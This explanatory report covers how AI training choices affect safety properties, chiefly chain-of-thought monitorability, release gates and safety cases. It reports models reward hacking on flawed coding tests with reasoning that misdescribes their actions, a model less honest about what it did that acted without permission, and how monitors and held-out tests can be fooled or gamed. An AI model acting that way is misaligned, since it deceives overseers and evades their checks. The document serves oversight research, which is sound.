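The safety test should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* found that fine-tuned models refused more harmless requests. On a test made up only of harmful requests, this greater tendency to refuse would look like an improvement. Missing answers can also make a model look safer. One small model that Latif and colleagues tested gave a final answer to only 64 percent of the prompts on AILuminate. Of those answers, 18.3 percent were unsafe, but counting the missing answers as safe lowers the rate to 11.7 percent.

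Repeated runs matter most when the change is small, because two runs with the same recipe can differ by chance. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, two runs that differed only in their random seed produced Llama models whose average answers were 183 and 283 tokens long. Testing also adds noise. Latif and colleagues twice compared the same trained model with the same starting model, using 200 prompts and matching recorded settings. The trained model's rate of unsafe answers was 3.0 points higher than the starting model's in the first comparison and 5.5 points lower in the second.

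The number of runs needed in each arm, meaning each version of the training being compared, follows from a standard formula:

$$n = 2\,(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.7 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe, and Δ is the true difference in safety. The z values, 1.96 and 0.84, correspond to a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. If σ is 3 points, detecting a fall of 3 points takes about 16 runs per arm.

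| Spread between runs | To detect a 2-point fall | 3-point fall | 5-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 points | 36 | 16 | 6 |
| 5 points | 99 | 44 | 16 |

These figures hold only if researchers already know the spread. If they have to estimate it from the same runs, they need one or two more runs per arm. A pilot with a few seeds should come first, because most safety tests have no good published estimate of the spread.

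With three runs per arm and a spread of 3 points, the chance of detecting a 3-point fall is at most 23 percent. The observed difference would have to reach 4.8 points to be significant, so a study this small that detected a 3-point fall would exaggerate it. Finding no significant difference would be almost no evidence that safety had not fallen. Showing that safety has not fallen by 3 points would take about 13 runs per arm if the true change is zero.

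Adding prompts takes less compute than adding runs but helps much less. With 313 prompts and a harmful-answer rate of 5 percent, the limited number of prompts adds a standard error of 1.2 points, which raises the number of runs needed from 16 to 19. Ten times as many prompts would bring that number back to 16, but even more prompts would not lower it further, because the remaining variation is between the trained models.

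Crossing the two components gives four versions of the training. With 8 runs of each, a study would have 16 runs with on-policy sampling and 16 without, and the same split for the penalty. These 32 runs are enough to estimate both average effects, and they are feasible for models with a few billion parameters. Testing whether the penalty matters only when sampling is off-policy takes more runs because it requires comparing two differences. Detecting a 3-point gap between those differences takes about 32 runs of each version, or 128 in total.

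## Judging a mixed case: reasoning that people can read

Researchers found some of the behaviour described so far only because models write down their reasoning. A TMax model wrote that its solution was cheating before submitting it, and Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking by reading chains of thought. This readability may be the most useful incidental safety benefit of current training. It is hard to judge as a whole because one part is tied to capability and the rest depends on the training recipe.

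Nobody chose readable reasoning for safety. In the conference talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) attributes it to luck. Korbak recalls that ten years earlier, researchers expected agents to be neural networks that reason in high-dimensional vector spaces. People could have judged such agents only by their behaviour. Instead, developers pretrained models on human writing and then found that the models solved harder problems if they wrote out the steps.

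*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper by about 40 authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. It describes readable reasoning as an opportunity for safety that may be fragile. A monitor, usually another language model, can read the reasoning and flag signs that the model that wrote it intends to misbehave. Monitorability is how well the monitor can tell from the reasoning what that model is doing.

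### Text as working memory

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. While the model works on a token, information moves only upwards through the stack. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down as a token, which it then reads as input. If a network has 60 layers and each step of a calculation needs at least one of them, the network can carry out at most 60 steps in a row before it has to write a token. A calculation with 600 steps, each depending on the one before, therefore needs at least about ten tokens.

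Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory. They distinguish this necessity to think out loud from a propensity to do so, where a model writes out steps it doesn't need to write. Only necessity creates a structural tie between written reasoning and capability, since a model that stopped writing would fail at the hard tasks. They say it is unclear how much of the misbehaviour that monitors have caught so far was visible because of necessity and how much because of propensity.

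The tie passes the removal test from earlier but does less well on relevance. Working memory has to carry information from one step to the next, but the task doesn't require the text to be understandable to a person or to contain everything that influenced the model's action. A model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. Current models mostly don't, because pretraining gave them a strong habit of using language as people do. That habit comes from the data, not from the difficulty of the problem.

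Legibility, meaning that a person can follow the text, therefore needs to be judged separately from whether the text matches what the model does. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes a similar distinction between legibility and coverage, where coverage means that the text contains the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. It proposes having a language model grade both, which takes little enough compute to repeat throughout training.

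### An advantage of not being selected

The lack of selection, which was a weakness for the benefits in earlier sections, also makes readable reasoning informative. In RLVR the reward depends on the final answer, so training changes the reasoning, much like the network's internal activity, only insofar as that helps the answer. A model that has learned to keep certain things out of its answers may still write them in its reasoning, because the reward has never penalized that. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the same rationale. It also says that OpenAI saw the value of monitoring the reasoning when it first developed reasoning models, so the benefit became an intended one early on, at least at OpenAI.

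Readable reasoning is awkward to repair through direct training. If calibration declines, a developer can add a term that rewards honest confidence. But if a developer rewards reasoning for looking harmless, the model may learn to produce harmless-looking reasoning regardless of what it then does. Korbak and colleagues list such direct supervision as one of four ways to lose monitorability. The others are long training on outcomes alone, indirect pressure from rewards aimed at something else, and new architectures that need less written reasoning.

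Process supervision, which Lightman and colleagues favoured partly for its safety, is a form of direct supervision. Korbak and colleagues accept that it could make models reason more safely and ask for research into the trade-off. Judging every step of the reasoning during training might improve the reasoning while making it a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

### A reward for staying in one language

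Legibility declined when a developer rewarded only correct results. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by RL directly from a pretrained model, without first having it imitate worked answers. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, which the accuracy score did not reflect.

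*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes two steps DeepSeek took to make the reasoning of its next model, R1, more readable. DeepSeek first trained the model with supervised learning on examples of reasoning, including some from R1-Zero that human annotators had corrected. It then added a term to the RL reward for keeping the reasoning in one language.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that in a smaller model with seven billion parameters, language consistency declined gradually during training without the language reward but stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, but the model trained with the reward did slightly worse on a coding benchmark. DeepSeek kept the reward anyway, on the grounds that people prefer output they can read.

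So a developer gave up a little performance to make the reasoning legible, but did it for usability, which means the safety benefit was still incidental. A company that hides the reasoning from its customers has less reason to do this. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* asks whether a model could instead think in any language, or in code, and translate only what the user sees. If that raised scores, selection for capability would favour it.

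The language reward also covers very little of what a monitor needs. A chain of thought can be entirely in English and still be too compressed to follow, or leave out the consideration that determined the answer.

The language a model reasons in can also change in a consistent direction. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) tracked models during GRPO training in several languages and found that their reasoning reverted to the language that dominated pretraining, while performance fell severely in languages with little training data. Because the change runs one way, it resembles a correlated response more than drift. It might even help a monitor that reads English, but users whose language has disappeared from the reasoning can no longer check that reasoning.

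### When the KL penalty pulls the reasoning away from the behaviour

The KL penalty should help keep reasoning legible, since it discourages the model from moving away from a reference model that writes ordinary prose. In June 2026, Satvik Golechha, Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published evidence that the penalty can also make reasoning a worse guide to behaviour. They describe the work, *Preliminary investigation*, as a small set of follow-up experiments.

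The researchers trained models by RL on programming problems so hard that the starting model solved fewer than 2 percent of them. The environment had known flaws that let a program pass the tests without solving the problem. In the instructions, the researchers described these flaws and asked the models not to use them, but the reward depended only on passing, and the models learned to use them. The researchers then compared runs with and without a KL penalty, using a language model to judge whether the trained models' reasoning matched what they went on to do.

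In all three pairs of runs with Olmo, a model with 32 billion parameters, reasoning matched behaviour less often when the penalty was on. In the one pair with Qwen, a model of the same size, the share of mismatched reasoning rose from about 70 percent without the penalty to nearly 100 percent with it.

The reward here depends on the program a model submits, but the penalty also applies to the reasoning that comes first. On average, it works like an extra reward for every token,

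$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where y_t is the token and y_{<t} is the text before it. The reference model rarely breaks the rules, so it rarely writes about breaking them, and a policy that does so openly pays for the difference. The reward pushes the program towards breaking the rule while the penalty pulls the reasoning back towards an ordinary attempt at the problem. The UK AISI researchers connect this to a framework from Google DeepMind, which predicts misleading reasoning whenever the text that scores well cannot describe the computation that earns the reward. Their addition is that a developer can create such a conflict without ever deciding to reward the reasoning.

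A made-up example shows when the conflict matters. Suppose the reference model reasons openly about breaking the rule once in 1,000 attempts, and then breaks it half the time. A policy that always takes this open route has a divergence of ln(1,000) + ln(2), or 7.6 nats. If the reference model also breaks the rule once in 100 attempts after ordinary reasoning, a policy that always takes this mismatched route has a divergence of ln(100), or 4.6 nats. Both routes earn the same reward, but the mismatched one incurs a smaller penalty, so training favours it. At the β of 0.02 that the researchers used, the difference is 0.06 of a point, but the reward does not offset it. Without a penalty, neither route has an advantage, and the policy may keep whichever habit it acquires first.

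If the model could break the rule after ordinary reasoning only once in 10,000 attempts, that route would incur a penalty of 9.2 nats, and the penalty would favour the open route. So the penalty does most harm where a model can act without first working out in words what to do. The UK AISI researchers identify the same condition with a different argument. They expect reasoning to stay matched when the task requires the model to write out the relevant steps, because the reward then outweighs the penalty.

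Two further experiments fit this explanation. When the researchers applied the penalty only to the program and left the reasoning free, the mismatch rate fell by about half. In the example above, this change would make the penalty 0.7 nats for the open route and leave it at 4.6 for the other. When they kept the full penalty but subtracted 0.5 from the reward for mismatched reasoning (passing the tests earned 4), nearly all the reasoning came to match. They are wary of recommending the second change because it trains the model against the same kind of judge that a developer would use as a monitor.

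The third result is that, in separate tests of behaviour, models whose reasoning matched their rule-breaking showed about three times as much misalignment as models whose reasoning did not. The researchers suggest that a model which reasons openly about breaking rules may absorb the habit more deeply and apply it elsewhere. Whether the KL penalty is good for safety therefore depends on which property a developer judges it by. A developer would have grounds to keep it if judging by legibility or by these behavioural tests, but grounds to remove it if judging by whether the reasoning can be trusted.

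The study is too small to show how often this happens. It used a few fixed flaws that worked on every problem, which makes them unusually easy to learn. Qwen's high mismatch rate without the KL penalty also means that the penalty wasn't the only cause, and the researchers suspect that Qwen's earlier training on correct reasoning contributed. They don't know whether the leading companies use the penalty. Many open recipes have dropped it, but the researchers say that on-policy distillation, which GLM-5 uses in its final stage, can create the same pressure.

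### GPT-6 Astra

The most important recent measurement comes from OpenAI, which was trying to preserve readable reasoning. On 3 September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain evidence of misbehaviour.

The measurement uses tests that OpenAI introduced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). A model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. For example, the testers may slip a hint into the prompt and ask the monitor whether it changed the answer. The score reflects both the share of cases the monitor catches and the share of innocent ones it clears. If the score is the product of the two rates, a monitor that catches 80 percent and clears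 90 percent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra writes less, and short reasoning often leaves out or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. The gap mostly closed at longer lengths, but it remained in two of the test environments. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, although OpenAI attributes part of that improvement to flaws in the tests. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra.

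Comparing the models at equal length is a sensible control, like comparing training methods at equal capability, but it doesn't remove the problem because people will use Astra at the lengths it actually writes. At its medium setting, Astra's reasoning is substantially shorter than Sol's, and more of it is empty or nearly empty.

The UK AISI also tested Astra, and OpenAI's system card gives the results. Astra's reasoning was generally understandable but more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases. The institute also measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any reasoning. Problems that the model gets right half the time would take a person 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. The institute warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result, and that it had little time for testing.

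The structural tie now covers fewer tasks than it did. A model needs text only for problems it can't solve internally, and greater capability seems to have moved that boundary by a factor of more than eight between two models. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning that a task requires, so longer and harder tasks should still produce reasoning that people can read.

### What caused the decline

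OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning. But it found that Astra can follow instructions about the style and content of its own reasoning much better than Sol could. Unlike in earlier models, this ability grew during RL, and as it did, Astra also got better at tasks without written reasoning. OpenAI is still investigating why.

Pachocki names three causes of declining monitorability. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, so the line between supervised and unsupervised text is less clear. Second, models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining has made them much smarter without any written reasoning. The last two are correlated responses in the sense used earlier, because developers selected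 for general capability and monitorability fell as a result.

That account is plausible, but it rests on comparing two finished products that differ in data, training and design. Nobody outside OpenAI can vary one of these and hold the others fixed. The cause matters because a developer can remove an accidental pressure from the next model's training, whereas a loss that comes from general capability will recur with every better model unless someone finds a way to counteract it.

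Astra also shows that wanting a safety benefit isn't enough to keep it. OpenAI had a test and reasons to care about the result, but released the model with a worse score. OpenAI cites other tests in which Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions, so by its own figures, one safety property got worse between the two models while another improved.

### Thinking without writing

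Part of the alarm about Astra concerned its architecture. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, reported that OpenAI had used a method called recurrent depth, or looped transformers, in part of the model. The network passes its internal state through the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token. Kahn mentions studies that found looped models can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. This is a clear case of selection for capability, because the method is attractive for its savings in computing power and its effect on monitoring is a by-product.

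OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning readable. Several experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because a competitor could adopt the method without the limit.

Looping does not by itself stop a model from writing out its reasoning. Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, points out that looping adds hidden computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, and that making a model larger has a similar effect. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* says that a model with 32 layers that runs through them twice is no harder to monitor than one with 64 layers that runs through them once. The important quantity is the total number of steps between tokens, however the developer reaches it. In the earlier example, running 20 of the 60 layers four times instead of once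 would bring that total to 120.

This quantity is called opaque serial depth. Researchers at Google DeepMind defined it, and Redwood Research has turned it into a specific measure of how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without text. It measures how much the architecture allows, which can be more than a trained model manages on the UK AISI's mathematics test, because a model may not learn to use all the depth it has. Korbak and colleagues also cite experimental models that reason in continuous internal states and might never need to express their reasoning in words.

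A deeper or looped network is therefore the substitute for written reasoning that could weaken the structural tie. Developers adopted written reasoning because for years it was the cheapest way to give a model more steps. If extra depth becomes cheaper for some problems, developers who choose by score and cost will use it there, and models will need to write out their reasoning only when a problem takes too many steps to solve internally.

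People disagreed about the value of that necessity before these measurements existed. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, written soon after OpenAI's first reasoning models, argued that rewarding results would make chains of thought untrustworthy, because a model would write whatever led to the right answer. A critic replied in the discussion under the post that, for any given level of capability, a weaker network that reasons at length in text is better than a stronger one that does the work internally. The UK AISI's experiments support the post's worry, since outcome rewards did produce reasoning that misdescribed behaviour. Astra's results suggest that selection for capability is eroding the arrangement the critic preferred, as more of the work moves inside the network.

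## Keeping a benefit by selecting for it

As Astra's release showed, measuring a benefit protects it only if a bad result changes what the developer does. A developer who wants a benefit to last can keep the component that produces it despite its drawbacks, reject training recipes that fail a safety test, train for the property directly, or shield the property from training pressure.

### Keeping the component

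Keeping the component requires the least understanding of its effects. A developer who leaves the KL penalty in place gets whatever effects it has on predictability, including ones nobody has thought to test. The drawback is lower reward or slower learning on every run, which the TMax and GLM-5 teams were unwilling to accept.

The protection can also weaken even if the component is kept, for example when the rewards get larger but β stays the same. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* warns more generally that lessons from other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

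Developers do accept large compute overheads for safety when they can see the danger. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company extended its monitoring of training and internal use. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the extended monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the inference compute that OpenAI monitors. None of the recipes described earlier came with an estimate of what the KL penalty does for safety, so its defenders had no estimated benefit to weigh against the lost reward.

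### The price of a gate

With a gate, developers can still change the recipe, but they reject any candidate that fails a safety test. In the earlier example of a company choosing among 100 recipes, the most capable one is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If half the recipes pass the safety test and safety is independent of capability, the best of the remaining 50 averages 2.25, so the gate lowers the expected capability of the chosen recipe by 0.26 standard deviations. Half the time, the most capable recipe passes the test and the gate makes no difference. Trying 200 recipes would bring the expected score back to 2.51.

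A negative correlation increases the loss of capability because the gate removes strong recipes more often than weak ones. At −0.3, the passing recipes are on average 0.24 standard deviations less capable than the whole set, and the top scorer passes only about one time in five. Getting back to 2.51 would take slightly more than 500 recipes.

| Correlation of capability and safety | Best recipe that passes | Price of the gate |
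|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 2.43 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 2.25 | 0.26 |
| −0.3 | 1.94 | 0.57 |
| −0.5 | 1.64 | 0.87 |

If safety and capability have a correlation of −0.3, the chosen recipe's expected safety rises from 0.75 standard deviations below the mean to about 0.6 above it. This assumes a perfect safety test. If test results correlate with true safety at only 0.5, and safety is independent of capability, the loss in capability stays at 0.26 standard deviations but the gain in safety falls from 0.80 to 0.40.

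The test also has to measure the right property. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many alignment tests and found an average rank correlation between tests of only 0.107. If test results are correlated this weakly across recipes too, a gate that raises the result on its own test by 0.80 standard deviations would raise the result on a typical other test by less than 0.09.

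### Safety cases before a training run

A developer can also require a safety check before training happens. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier RL run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development, including training.

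Rejecting a run in advance saves compute, but the evidence is weaker because the model doesn't exist yet. Smaller runs can provide some evidence. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it trained and evaluated models at smaller scale.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the proposal by Bu (卜), describes how OpenAI wants the review to work. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and the guidelines cover only RL training.

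A safety case built from a list of known risks will miss an incidental benefit that nobody has listed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has a similar worry about the proposal's reliance on enumeration in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A developer could reduce the problem by requiring each safety case to explain every change from the previous training recipe, so that someone at least has to ask what a deleted component was doing.

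The same post describes a gate that stopped a release. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release but kept the base model for new RL runs, so it lost only a round of post-training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model would not have been good for users. Its safety failures were therefore also product defects, so the case is weak evidence about whether a developer would reject a model that customers preferred.

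### Training for the property

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested the effect of rewarding good behaviour directly. They chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and had a language model write realistic conversations that test them in twelve domains, from law to engineering. They trained one model on these conversations for 5 percent of its RL training, rewarding it for showing the trait, and on OpenAI's standard data for the rest. They trained a comparison model with the same amount of compute on standard data alone.

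The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 independently built tests, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 tests and declined significantly on three. These gains depended on rewarding the traits. A model trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while the trait reward improved seven.

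Direct training also seems to reduce capability little, if at all. The trait-trained model scored 76.2 percent on GPQA, compared with 71.5 percent for the comparison model, and 30.5 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, compared with 23.4 percent. A developer who looked only at these scores would keep the trait data. However, the data did make the model more cautious, raising refusals in everyday chats from 1.5 to 2.7 percent.

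It is less certain how far such training transfers. In a separate run that used only health conversations, the score for avoiding reward hacks on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large gain, though much hacking remained. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a less encouraging result. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training data consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough for models used mostly for chat but not for agents that act through tools. When Anthropic repeated the training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour in its agent test fell only slightly and soon levelled off.

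### Safety training that withstands later training

Later training can erase a safety benefit even when developers deliberately trained for it. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained Qwen and Mistral models for safety and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. The further fine-tuning moved a model from its starting point, the more its safety reward fell, though larger models lost less. Replay and similar remedies help only if whoever does the later training uses them, so the researchers tried to build the protection into the safety training.

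Their method, FRPO, maximises the worst average reward that later training could leave, if that training moves the policy by no more than a set distance:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{Q:\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, \pi) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[r] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here Q is the policy after the later training and ρ is the distance, averaged over prompts. For small ρ, the inner minimum is roughly the average reward minus $\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(r)}$, so FRPO gives up some average reward to make the reward more consistent.

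Suppose one model earns a safety reward of 0.9 on every reply, while another earns 1 on 92 percent of its replies and 0 on the rest. Ordinary RL would select the second model, which has the higher average. But if ρ is 0.05 nats, later training could lower that average to 0.82 by making the bad replies more common. Reweighting the first model's replies can't lower its average, so FRPO would select the first model.

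In the experiments, FRPO substantially reduced the loss of safety, whether the later training used imitation or RL, and the models still learned the new task. The formula alone could not guarantee this, because most of the mathematics runs moved the model by up to 0.3 nats per token. Over a 200-token reply, that adds up to as much as 60 nats, which is enough to make almost any reply certain.

FRPO can also protect a skill. After further training on code, models that had learned mathematics with FRPO had 22 percent higher accuracy on a mathematics benchmark than models that had learned it with GRPO. Developers who want more capable models therefore have a reason to adopt FRPO. But it protects only what the reward measures, so using it for mathematics would not specifically protect safety.

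Jagadeesh and colleagues found that trait training may also have a lasting effect. They fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, then ran three broader alignment tests. Scores fell by an average of 0.10 for the trait-trained model and 0.36 for a model that had not yet gone through RL. Because the comparison model had not gone through RL, the protection could come from RL in general rather than from the traits. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

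### Shielding the property

A developer can shield a property by hiding it from whatever computes the reward. For example, to keep reasoning readable, OpenAI has a policy that the automated graders that score a model's attempts during RL should not see the chain of thought. Shielding suits properties that nobody knows how to reward safely, but it also deprives the grader of evidence that could help it catch cheating.

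The policy has been hard to follow. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that an automated check found that graders had read the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster ones. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Anthropic made the same mistake in 8 percent of RL episodes for three of its models.

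Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion but explained how the tests could miss some damage. The affected grader scored 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Suppose the model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1 percent of those, and the grader marked it down each time. Only 15 attempts in a million would be affected (the review's figure is ten times too high), and the monitorability score would probably not change. But frontier RL runs are so large that the penalties might still teach the model to stop mentioning such goals. The reviewer tentatively puts the chance that the training suppressed something this concerning at 3 percent.

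Shielding a property also doesn't remove indirect pressure on it. Redwood Research notes that RL on a model's outputs can change its reasoning too, and that a new model that learns from older models' outputs may inherit unreliable reasoning from them. Developers therefore still have to test a shielded property, as OpenAI did with Astra.

### When the measure becomes the target

The main objection to selecting for safety is that once a measure becomes a target, it stops tracking the property it was meant to measure. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right. Similarly, an agent rewarded for asking before it deletes files might learn to ask only when the situation resembles its training.

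Held-out tests, which play no part in training, can reveal this. The 53 tests of the trait-trained model were all held out, and 16 of them used data from real users. The model did better than the comparison on 14 of those 16, but its average gain across the 16 was 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 on the other 37. This suggests that gains in real use may be smaller than the overall average of 9.1 points. It doesn't prove that the model was exploiting artificial tests, because the tests differ in how much room they leave for improvement.

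A held-out test fails if the model can tell that it is being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking this awareness and setting thresholds that block a run. The test can also omit the relevant behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures during internal use that the company's existing tests had not captured.

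Another reply is to use the measure only to reject training recipes, never as a reward. The model then can't learn to pass during a training run, because passing isn't rewarded. Developers also learn at most one bit from each pass-or-fail result.

The protection weakens if developers keep retrying. Suppose a recipe that ought to fail has a 10 percent chance of passing by luck. A team that submits it ten times, with trivial changes each time, has a 65 percent chance of getting it through. To prevent this, the developer has to count the attempts and replace the test when it has been used too often.

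Repairing a model after each failure carries the same risk. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz argues that iteration can work if developers use failures to find the underlying problem, but that patching each failure as it appears only postpones a larger one. But OpenAI built new tests from the July incidents, and says that improving the model's results on them made it safer in actual use.

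Outsiders can be responsible for some of the measures. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable.

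### What competitors change

Applying a gate delays a developer's releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new reviews slow releases. Mowshowitz thought that withholding GPT-6.1 Astra left Anthropic in a strong position, and urged Anthropic to hold back its own next top models in return. He wanted it to do so without a public commitment, because an agreement between competitors might raise antitrust problems. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. If competitors adopted the same gate, each would still release later, but none could get ahead by skipping it.

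Safeguards that reduce capability, such as OpenAI's limit on looping in Astra, face the same pressure. Trait training is less exposed, at least according to OpenAI's figures, because the trait-trained model's capability scores did not fall. The known shielding failures at OpenAI and Anthropic were accidents, not decisions to gain an advantage. Redwood Research expects such mistakes to become more likely as companies hand more of AI development to AI systems.
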